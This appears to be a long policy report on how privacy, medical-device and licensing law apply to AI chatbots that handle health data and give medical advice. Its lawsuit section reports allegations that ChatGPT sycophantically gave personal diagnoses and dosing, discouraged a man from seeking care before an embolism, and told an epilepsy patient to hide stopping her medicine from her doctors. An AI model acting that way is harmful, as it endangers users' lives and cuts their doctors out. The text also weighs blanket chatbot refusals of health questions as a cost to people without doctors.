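The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies outside HIPAA to tell people about certain breaches. It covers makers of personal health records, which the FTC describes as electronic records that can draw on several sources and are "managed, shared, and controlled by or primarily for the individual". For example, the rule could cover a diet app that takes users' weight from what they type in and calorie figures from restaurant menus.

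If a breach exposes unencrypted health data, the company must notify the people affected, the FTC and, in some cases, the media. The current version of the rule, in force since July 2024, gives the company at most 60 days from discovering the breach to tell them.

The FTC's *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) takes the position that an app causes a "breach" if it discloses sensitive health information without the user's permission, even if no hacker is involved. The commission first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a company that offers discounts on medicines, for giving Facebook and Google information about users' prescriptions and illnesses after promising not to. GoodRx paid $1.5 million.

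The rule fits a chatbot with connected medical records quite well, because the chatbot combines data from clinics, watches and the user's own messages, mainly for the user's benefit. It less clearly covers an ordinary chat in which someone mentions a rash. The company could argue that a general chatbot, like an email account, is not a health record. The FTC does not appear to have tested the question in a case against a chatbot company, and it may be reluctant to, because Andrew Ferguson, who became its chair in 2025, had voted against the 2024 version of the rule.

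### Washington's law

Some states have gone further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects "consumer health data", meaning information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. It excludes data that HIPAA already covers but includes health facts that a company infers from other information. For example, if a chatbot guesses that a woman is pregnant because she avoids soft cheese and wine, that guess could be protected.

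According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, a company needs a person's consent to collect or use health data beyond what is strictly necessary for the service she asked for. If she asks a chatbot to explain her cholesterol result, the company can presumably process that result to answer her. Training a future model on the conversation is harder to justify as necessary for that answer, so the company would probably need her consent first. An opt-out setting she has never noticed is unlikely to be enough.

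Sharing the data requires separate consent, and selling them requires a signed authorisation. People can see their data, withdraw consent and have the data deleted. Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, says a company has 45 days to answer a request, which can be extended once by another 45. The company must also pass deletion requests on to anyone it shared the data with, and it has up to six months to clear its backups.

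Washington's attorney general enforces the act, and individuals can also sue, which is unusual for a privacy law. The first person to do so sued Amazon on 10 February 2025, according to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025). That case concerns location data that Amazon's code allegedly collected through other companies' phone apps. Neither it nor another suit, against a cannabis retailer, tests how the act applies to a chatbot.

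Suing is also hard because plaintiffs must prove an actual injury, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out, and Washington's consumer law requires an injury to their business or property. Someone humiliated by a leaked diagnosis may therefore have no claim unless the leak also caused harm such as the loss of her job. If she wins, she can recover her lawyer's fees, and the court can triple her damages up to $25,000, according to Chambers' *Litigation 2025*.

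The act covers Washington residents and people whose data a company collects in the state. Nevada has a similar law, but individuals cannot sue under it. In much of the country, people have to rely on general privacy laws or the FTC.

### Europe and the UK

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, treats health data as a "special category", whoever holds it. A cholesterol result therefore remains health data when it moves from a hospital in Lyon to a chatbot company in California that serves people in France. The UK kept nearly the same rules after it left the EU.

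European courts interpret "health data" broadly. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription. Asking a chatbot which of those medicines to take with a statin reveals at least as much about a person's health.

To use health data, a chatbot company needs both an ordinary legal ground for handling personal data, such as a contract with the user, and an exception to the general ban on processing special categories of personal data. A hospital can rely on an exception for medical care by professionals bound to secrecy. For a consumer chatbot, the realistic exception is usually the user's explicit consent. The company has to explain what the user is agreeing to, a pre-ticked box does not count, and the user can withdraw consent later. Agreeing to get an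 answer is also different from agreeing to let the company train on the conversation.

Explicit consent works fairly well when a user connects her medical records, because the company can ask for it at that moment. It works badly in an ordinary chat, where she may mention health facts at any point, among questions about recipes and travel. Those facts may also be about someone else. If she describes her father's heart medicine, the system then holds his health data too, and she can't give explicit consent for him. No chatbot company has an obvious solution to this.

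OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. People there could still paste a test result into ordinary ChatGPT.

Regulators in both places have fined companies that failed to protect sensitive data. In 2021, Finland's data protection authority fined Vastaamo, a chain of psychotherapy clinics, €608,000 for poor security and for failing to report a breach in time. A criminal had stolen therapy notes and used them to blackmail patients. In June 2025, the UK's Information Commissioner fined the American genetic testing company 23andMe £2.31 million for failing to protect the data of more than 155,000 people in Britain. 23andMe's position is closer to a chatbot company's, because it sold its tests directly to consumers.

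### A deleted psychiatric note

Suppose a man uploads a psychiatrist's note to a chatbot so that it can explain his diagnosis. He regrets this and deletes the conversation, but the company does not immediately remove the note from its servers. Ten days later, hackers break in and copy the note, which is unencrypted and has his name on it.

The table shows who has to tell him under each set of rules, and what he can then demand.

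| Rules | Who must tell him | Deadline | What he can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, if his hospital supplied the chatbot | The hospital, once the chatbot company has alerted it | 60 days at most | A copy of his record and corrections to it, but not its deletion |
| FTC rule, for a consumer chatbot | The chatbot company, if the rule covers it | 60 days at most | Nothing beyond the notice |
| Washington law, for a consumer chatbot | The chatbot company, under the state's separate breach law | 30 days | Access, deletion, and compensation if he can prove injury to his business or property |
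| GDPR and its UK version | The chatbot company, if the risk to him is high | Without undue delay, and the regulator normally within 72 hours | A copy of his data, deletion, and compensation that can include distress |

In the second and third rows, his psychiatrist has no duty to warn him about the leak. According to Pierce's *FTC Mandates Vendors Notify Patients of Breaches in Health Information*, the health record company must do so if it isn't the doctor's business associate. He may therefore hear about the leak only in an email from a company whose service he has stopped using.

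HIPAA's rules on notice are stronger than its remedies. A patient can complain to HHS, which can fine the hospital or the chatbot company, but cannot sue under HIPAA itself. The patient might still have a claim under state law, for example for negligence.

His right to deletion would probably not have helped him in any of these places, because Washington and European law give a company more than ten days to act. If he had deleted the note a year earlier and the company had failed to remove it, that failure alone would probably have broken the law in Washington or Europe. Under federal law, the FTC could have accused the company of deception if it had promised to delete such data within 30 days.

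If the company had a legitimate reason to keep the note, such as a court order, not deleting it might be lawful everywhere. The company would still have to protect the note and tell him about the breach.

### Proposals to close the gap

The most important federal proposal is the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician, introduced in November 2025. The Senate health committee approved it 22–0 on 30 July 2026 and sent its version to the full Senate on 4 August (U.S. Congress, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December.

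The bill would cover information about a person's health even if no doctor or hospital had held it. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, people could see, correct and move their data, and have them deleted within 30 days. A company would need written permission to sell the data or use them for marketing, and could not give them to a government agency without a warrant, subpoena or similar legal order. Stronger state laws would remain in force. But individuals could not sue, so a man in Ohio whose psychiatric note leaked would still depend on federal agencies to act.

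Two of the bill's provisions matter particularly for chatbots. Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026) reports that HHS would have to write binding rules on how much health data companies may use to train and run AI models. HIPAA lets an organisation treat data as de-identified once it has removed a fixed list of details, such as names and dates. The bill would instead require an expert to conclude that the risk of identifying someone is very small. This stricter test is better for chats, which can reveal who wrote them without containing anything on the list.

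The bill leaves most of the details to rules that the agencies would have 18 months to write. Liu considers this the part most likely to fail. HHS issued a rule in April 2024 that gave extra protection to reproductive health records, and a federal judge in Texas struck it down nationwide in June 2025. The bill would give HHS clearer authority, but Liu expects an agency worried about lawsuits to write narrow rules.

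In June 2026, US lawmakers proposed a ban on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*), but it does not appear to have passed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a health privacy bill in December 2025, and the legislature has since passed a new one. On its campaign page, *Protect New Yorkers' Private Health Information*, the ACLU urges her to sign the new bill, but it is unclear whether she has. State lawmakers also introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), though many are not about health data.

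In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening some of the EU's data protection rules. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach to the regulator, and would have to report it only if the risk to people is high. AI developers would have more leeway when their training data incidentally contain special categories of personal data, such as health information. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree before such changes can take effect.

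### Should chatbots have the same duties as hospitals?

Supporters of stronger duties argue that a psychiatric note is just as sensitive on a chatbot company's server as in a hospital. The person who uploads it has little bargaining power and may not know that the rules have changed. A company can also loosen its promises after people have come to rely on them. In November 2026, OpenAI did this with its July promise not to train on chats that use connected health data. With a legal minimum, users would not have to check the policy every few months, and careful companies would not lose out to careless ones.

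Critics can reply that HIPAA is a poor model. It lets hospitals use and share records for treatment, payment and many business operations without asking the patient. Hospitals could hardly function without that freedom, but a chatbot company that had it might be able to do more with a conversation than Washington's law allows. HIPAA also gives patients no general right to have their records deleted.

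Health data are also much harder to separate from other information in a chatbot than in a clinic. A company could apply the strictest rules to every conversation, which would be expensive, or scan conversations for signs of illness, which is itself intrusive. A small developer might block health questions altogether, protecting privacy but harming people who have no doctor to ask. Liu has a related worry that cautious regulators would give a step count the same protection as a fertility log.

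These are good objections to copying HIPAA, but they are much weaker against a few specific duties. A company can delete data when a user asks, get permission before selling health data and report a breach without first deciding whether each conversation, such as one about a recipe, is medical. Washington State already requires the first two, and people there can still use chatbots. Limits on training are more difficult because real conversations can help developers find and correct dangerous answers. Asking users clearly before training on their health chats would keep some of that benefit, although probably fewer people would agree than now leave the training setting on.

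The original Senate bill would have required developers to tell users that HIPAA does not apply, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Senate bill aims to close HIPAA gap for wearable health data*. The committee seems to have dropped this measure, one of the cheapest. Alston & Bird reports that the committee's version no longer contains the separate notices about wellness data and about records that leave a provider at the patient's request. The man with the psychiatric note could have read such a notice before he uploaded anything, though a notice would not make the data safer.

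## Where health information ends and medical advice begins

Privacy law limits who may hold a person's cholesterol result. Separate rules limit who may tell him what to do about it. Suppose a 45-year-old man who takes no medicines gets an LDL result of 190 mg/dL, which a European laboratory would report as 4.9 mmol/L. He could ask a chatbot four questions:

- What is LDL cholesterol?
- What does a reading of 190 mean for me?
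- Should I consider a statin?
- Which statin should I take, and at what dose?

Explaining what LDL is counts as health information, since any encyclopedia does it, while choosing a dose is medical advice, which normally only a doctor or another licensed prescriber gives. The other two answers are harder to classify. American guidelines recommend a statin for almost every adult with an LDL of 190 or more, so a chatbot that properly explains such a result to a user has nearly told him to consider taking one.

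### What counts as a medical device in the US

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, or for certain other purposes. Software alone can meet this definition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires more evidence for devices that pose more risk.

Whether the FDA treats an app as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, the purpose its maker gives it. The FDA looks at labels and advertising, but it can also consider the app's design and distribution. It could still treat an app that its maker calls "educational" as a device if the app asks for a user's LDL, age and blood pressure and returns a statin dose.

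In 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device. One exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Telling the man to walk more and eat more fibre fits this description, but telling him that 190 suggests an inherited cholesterol disorder does not. The FDA also has a policy of leaving low-risk wellness products alone. In *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker advises companies that want to benefit from this policy to keep specific diseases out of their claims.

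Another exemption covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps professionals make decisions about patients. It has four conditions:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an EKG.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's results or a guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health care professional.
- The professional can check the reasons for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

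A chatbot that advises the man directly fails the condition about professionals. If the same model suggested that his doctor consider a statin and cited the guideline, it could be exempt. The difference makes sense, because a doctor is more likely than he is to notice a mistake.

Software that doesn't qualify for an exemption may still go unregulated, because the FDA has also listed types of software that may be devices but that it does not intend to regulate. One type goes through a checklist of symptoms, suggests possible conditions and advises when to see a provider. Another uses facts such as age and sex to pass on preventive recommendations from established authorities. Much of what chatbots do resembles these examples. The suggestion to consider a statin might fit, but choosing a dose for one person is much harder to include. The FDA seems to have had fixed questionnaires in mind, and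 it is unclear whether the list covers a language model that can move from a checklist to a treatment plan within one conversation.

### The guidance of January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the FDA revised its guidance documents on wellness products and clinical decision support. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI. They also consider it unusual for the FDA to make such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

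The main change to decision support concerns recommendations to professionals. Since 2022, the FDA had regarded software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of several options. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate, as may often be the case with a statin for someone with an LDL of 190. But according to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the guidance leaves the FDA's separate policies on software for patients and caregivers in place, so this change makes little difference to the man's chatbot.

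Makers of wearables gained more. In July 2025, the FDA had sent Whoop a warning letter about its wristband's blood pressure estimates, which the company called a wellness feature. The FDA considered such estimates inherently connected with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the January guidance, they can count as a wellness feature if they meet certain conditions, including that the company does not claim they can diagnose. However, JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that a product's functions, as well as its claims, can bring it under FDA oversight. References to disease, advice for urgent decisions and reliance on unvalidated data increase that risk.

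On 7 January, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. It described how a maker could show that its software works in patients. None of these documents has the force of law. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* describes guidance as the agency's current thinking, so a future commissioner could take a stricter view of the same products without a new act of Congress.

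### Europe and the UK

The EU also starts from the maker's intended purpose, as stated in the label, instructions and advertising. General-purpose software does not become a medical device just because someone uses it for health, and lifestyle software is exempt. But the EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that advises professionals. If the maker intends its software to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the software is normally at least a class IIa device, whoever reads the answer. An independent body must assess it before the maker can sell it. If a wrong answer could cause serious harm or death, the software falls into class IIb or III, which have stricter requirements.

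The UK uses a similar definition, but the rules in Great Britain still follow an older European system. Much medical software there falls into class I, which lets manufacturers assess and register their own products. Under the British regulator's guidance, a notice that a product is not a medical device doesn't help if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

The table applies these rules to a product whose maker sells it specifically to answer the man's questions. A general chatbot is harder to classify.

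| Answer to the man | US | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What LDL is | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| What 190 means for him | Possibly a device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules | Probably a device, class IIa or higher | Probably a device, often class I |
| Whether to consider a statin | Probably a device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules if the advice comes from an established guideline | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, often class I |
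| Which statin and what dose | Device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, class depends on the product |

Ada, the symptom checker that helped people in the German trial, is certified in Europe as a class IIa medical device, so European rules have not kept consumer health software off the market. But Ada uses fixed questions and changes slowly, which makes it far easier to assess than a chatbot that can discuss anything and gets a new model every few months.

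### Do disclaimers keep chatbots outside the rules?

Critics object that disclaimers about diagnosis and treatment, such as OpenAI's and Microsoft's, let a company avoid medical device rules while people use its product to decide whether to go to hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT Health, argue that such products work as triage tools regardless of their disclaimers. They quote OpenAI's description of the January product, which included judging "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". A company that describes its product this way would struggle to argue that it never intended the product to give advice on urgency.

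In the US, a disclaimer probably protects a company less than these critics fear, because the FDA can consider the product's design despite the disclaimer, as it did with Whoop. The agency's decision not to enforce its rules against many symptom tools probably protects companies more. Removing every disclaimer from ChatGPT would not bring it under review unless the FDA also decided to act.

Whether the FDA should act is a separate question. If it treated a whole general chatbot as a device, OpenAI might have to wait for approval before a new model could explain what LDL is. A cautious company could make its chatbot refuse health questions. The man would then return to a search engine, which can show him the same guideline and the same bad advice without any review. Regulating the whole chatbot would also be odd because people don't expect a medical encyclopedia to pass clinical trials.

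This argument works well for the explanation of LDL but poorly for the dose. An encyclopedia contains neither the man's kidney results nor a recommendation that he take 40 mg. The FDA already regulates software by function, so one product can contain both regulated and unregulated parts. OpenAI could in principle offer general explanations freely and submit its dosing advice for review, but one model produces both, and the man can get from one to the other with a single follow-up question. A company would need a reliable way to detect when a conversation had moved from general explanation to personal advice.

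Testing before release would restrict information much less than full device review, since a chatbot that passed could still answer all four of the man's questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before it reaches the market, as medical devices do. At a minimum, they want independent evidence that a product handles emergencies safely before its maker offers it widely.

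OpenAI already had physicians test its health feature extensively before the July launch, so the main additions would be independent testers and published results. That seems a modest demand for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but someone would have to decide what counts as passing. The replication of the Mount Sinai test showed that results can depend heavily on the format, and a badly designed test could give high scores to models that refer everyone to hospital. Testers would also need fresh cases for each new model, because companies could train on the old ones.

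### Practising medicine without a licence

Unlike device law, which regulates products, licensing law regulates people who practise medicine. In California, section 2052 of the Business and Professions Code forbids anyone without a licence to diagnose, treat or prescribe for another person's condition, or to advertise that they do. Explaining LDL in a newspaper clearly isn't any of these, but telling a particular man that he has a cholesterol disorder and should take 40 mg of atorvastatin looks very much like diagnosing and prescribing, at least when a human does it.

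How the law applies to a chatbot is much less clear. It forbids "any person" to practise medicine without a licence, and a company can count as a person, but medical boards have traditionally pursued human beings. OpenAI can argue that it supplies a tool for finding information and treats nobody. The man could reply that his conversation felt like a consultation. No court appears to have decided who is right.

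California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, applies the state's existing restrictions on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. Their advertising and products also can't use words that suggest a licensed human is providing the "care, advice, reports, or assessments". An AI that introduced itself as Dr Patel, a cardiologist, would clearly violate the law.

AB 489 therefore restricts who the chatbot appears to be, and its limits don't follow the man's four questions. A chatbot presented as a doctor could break the law by explaining what LDL is, while a chatbot that didn't suggest a licensed person was answering could name a statin and a dose without breaking it. The law protects people from deception about who is answering, but a user who knows he is talking to software can still get dangerous advice.

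Oregon passed a law in 2025 that stops AI from using nursing titles, so a product sold there as an "AI nurse" could break the law however good its answers were. In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and limited the professional's own use of AI largely to supporting tasks. The Illinois law covers what the AI does as well as its title, but it is limited to mental health, so it doesn't apply to a question about cholesterol.

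### What the companies' own rules allow

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", including medical advice, without suitable involvement by a licensed professional. Some news outlets took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing people's health. OpenAI replied that the chatbot's behaviour had not changed.

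Read literally, the rule is hard to reconcile with the product. In its July announcement, OpenAI invited users to compare new results with old ones and explore the options a doctor had discussed. Once the man has connected his record, ChatGPT can hardly explain his 190 without tailoring the answer to him. OpenAI also said the feature supports professional care without replacing it, and encouraged users to discuss medical decisions with their provider. The rule makes more sense if it is mainly aimed at customers who offer such advice to others, such as a website that sells ChatGPT's statin recommendations as its own medical service.

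Anthropic makes this distinction more clearly. Under its usage policy from September 2025, a business that uses Claude to give consumers medical guidance must have a qualified professional review it first and must disclose the use of AI. General advice on sleep, diet or exercise is exempt. But no professional checks the answer when someone uses Anthropic's own product to ask about his LDL cholesterol. Google tells users in its terms not to rely on its generative AI services for medical advice, although it also sells a health coach.

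The products therefore go further than their written limits allow. ChatGPT gave Fowler an F for his heart health, which was plainly a personal assessment, and some answers in the respiratory study advised people to change their prescriptions. The companies try to prevent such answers, but the terms of use do not stop the model from producing them.

After something has gone wrong, a company can still point to the notices as a warning, or as evidence that the user misused the product. Their legal effect varies between countries. In the UK, a business can't use its consumer terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. In the US, a jury may have to decide whether a line saying the chatbot may make mistakes was an adequate warning for the advice that followed.

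### The Winters lawsuit

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida man and former pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026, asking a California court to decide where health information ends and medical advice begins. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports his allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs, nearly killed him. This is the case mentioned earlier in which ChatGPT allegedly tailored its answers to his religion.

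The conversations quoted in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) moved from information to advice much as the four questions about cholesterol did. In 2024, Winters asked general questions about how his bowel and prostate conditions were connected. That October, he asked why his thigh went numb, and GPT-4o listed possible causes and told him to consult a provider. In February 2025, it interpreted a prostate test for him and offered to help with a treatment plan, including medicines. It then wrote a three-step plan with specific supplements and foods to avoid. The complaint alleges that the conversations contained fewer disclaimers as they got longer.

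According to the complaint, GPT-4o eventually diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It advised Winters to stay in a recliner and limit his movement, and suggested that his dizzy spells would not be serious until he had eight to ten more. On 13 July 2025, hours before the embolism, he asked about tenderness in his groin and whether to go to hospital. The chatbot called the tenderness "not something dangerous". His doctors later told him that his immobility had probably caused the clots.

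These are allegations, and Winters's lawyers chose the quotations from several hundred messages. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT is not designed to replace a health care provider, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). OpenAI could also argue that Winters ignored relatives who urged him to get care. His lawyers would answer that the chatbot persuaded him to ignore them, and that it had his X-rays and laboratory results when it did.

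### The legal theories

Four of the eight claims concern product liability and negligence. Winters argues that GPT-4o had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn him adequately. According to the complaint, the only warning was a short line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes and that users should check important information. A court has to consider whether this line described the danger clearly enough, which is a separate question from how warnings affect people's behaviour.

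Another claim relies on the licensing laws. California lets an injured person use a broken safety law as evidence of negligence, and Winters has to show four things:

- OpenAI broke the law in question.
- This caused his injury.
- The law exists to prevent that kind of injury.
- It exists to protect people like him.

If he succeeds, the court presumes that OpenAI was careless unless OpenAI proves otherwise. His strongest argument relies on the general ban on unlicensed practice, but the court would have to accept that a chatbot company can practise medicine. His use of AB 489 looks weak. That law took effect almost six months after his embolism, and courts don't usually apply new duties to past conduct. The complaint also relies on the chatbot's confident tone and access to his history, which are not the same as claiming to be a doctor.

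The other claims concern unfair business practices, privacy and Altman's personal role in shortening safety tests. In parts of the complaint, Winters seeks damages under a law about people who have died, although he is alive, so his lawyers probably reused text from earlier cases. A judge could let them correct this.

Winters wants money and a court order pausing ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that his lawyers want chatbots held to the standard of a licensed physician. They also want chatbots to refuse any question about a diagnosis or treatment, with no way for users to get around the refusal. Such a rule might have protected Winters, but it would also stop a chatbot from telling the man with an LDL of 190 that he should talk to a doctor about statins. Another request is for the chatbot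 to end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help, which could make an emergency worse unless it first told the person to call an ambulance.

American courts have long hesitated to hold publishers liable for bad information. In 1991, a federal appeals court considered the case of two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. Applying California law, it held that the ideas in a book are not a product for the purposes of strict liability, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot's medical statements deserve similar treatment. But GPT-4o used Winters's own records to write its advice for him, whereas a book gives every reader the same text. That difference is probably why his complaint covers design features such as memory and sycophancy at length, as well as the wrong answers.

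A recent case offers him some support. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, the judge let most claims against Character.AI proceed and rejected its argument that the US Constitution's free speech protection covered the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That early ruling came from a federal court in Florida, so it does not bind the California court.

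A new EU directive will make it easier for people injured by software to begin a claim, because it explicitly counts software as a product. Member states have to apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants will still have to show that the software was defective and caused their injury.

### Other suits, and where they stand

Another family sued OpenAI in May 2026, before the Winters case, although The Next Web, citing Futurism, describes Winters as the first case of its kind. Their son died of an accidental overdose after ChatGPT allegedly recommended drug doses. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that they also accuse OpenAI of unlicensed practice and say that such detailed personal advice goes against the company's own safety metrics. Like Winters, they want OpenAI to pause its health products. CBS News' *ChatGPT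 gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes another case, in which a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment.

The clearest example of advice on a dose comes from a suit filed on 27 October by the parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that she reduced her daily lamotrigine from 400 mg to nothing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* adds the allegation that the chatbot advised her to hide the change from her doctors. No court has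 tested these allegations, but if the messages are as described, OpenAI would find it very hard to present them as general information.

State governments have taken a different approach. On 14 October, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, and dangerous medical advice is one of their examples (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued on similar grounds in June. The states avoid the question of whether a chatbot can practise medicine, because they only have to show that OpenAI misled consumers about what it was selling.

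All these cases are at an early stage. In February, a California court combined twelve earlier suits against OpenAI, most of them apparently about psychological harm and suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Rulings there on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect the medical cases. No ruling on Winters's claims appears to have been published by early December.

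A win for Winters would be weak evidence of how safe today's chatbots are, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* describes that model as notoriously sycophantic. But the ruling could make companies responsible for the personal medical advice their newer models give.

### Utah lets AI prescribe

Utah has explicitly authorised some AI care. A state office can relax particular rules for a company during a trial if the company accepts conditions and supervision. In January 2026, this allowed a company called Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could issue others in that class on its own.

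If the man's doctor had already put him on a statin and his tablets were about to run out, a system like this could renew his prescription. The doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose, so the AI mainly has to check for reasons not to continue, such as new muscle pain or another medicine that interacts with the statin. This could easily do some good, because people who can't get an appointment sometimes stop taking their tablets. The danger is that the AI keeps renewing a medicine that a doctor would have stopped.

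A second pilot, which began on 5 October, goes further. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The company calls this a first in the US. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

Supervision becomes lighter as the number of patients grows:

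| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Acne is a sensible first condition for an AI to handle because patients can photograph it, it is rarely urgent, and they usually lose only a few weeks if a cream doesn't work. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, however, so the AI still has to ask the right questions.

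These patient numbers are small for detecting rare mistakes. If doctors saw no serious error in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of patients. With no serious error in 500 patients, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream, but for a medicine like lamotrigine, where a wrong dose can kill, regulators would need far more patients or a much longer period in which a doctor approves every decision.

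Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal device law, so the FDA could still intervene. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI prescribe only if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the software.

Utah's AI prescribers are, in one respect, more strictly controlled than a general chatbot. Nolla's AI can prescribe only a few skin treatments, and doctors have to check at least some of its decisions. ChatGPT can't send anything to a pharmacy, but it can discuss any medicine with anyone, and no doctor has to look at the conversation. Wan already had her tablets, so she didn't need a prescription to act on the schedule her parents describe.
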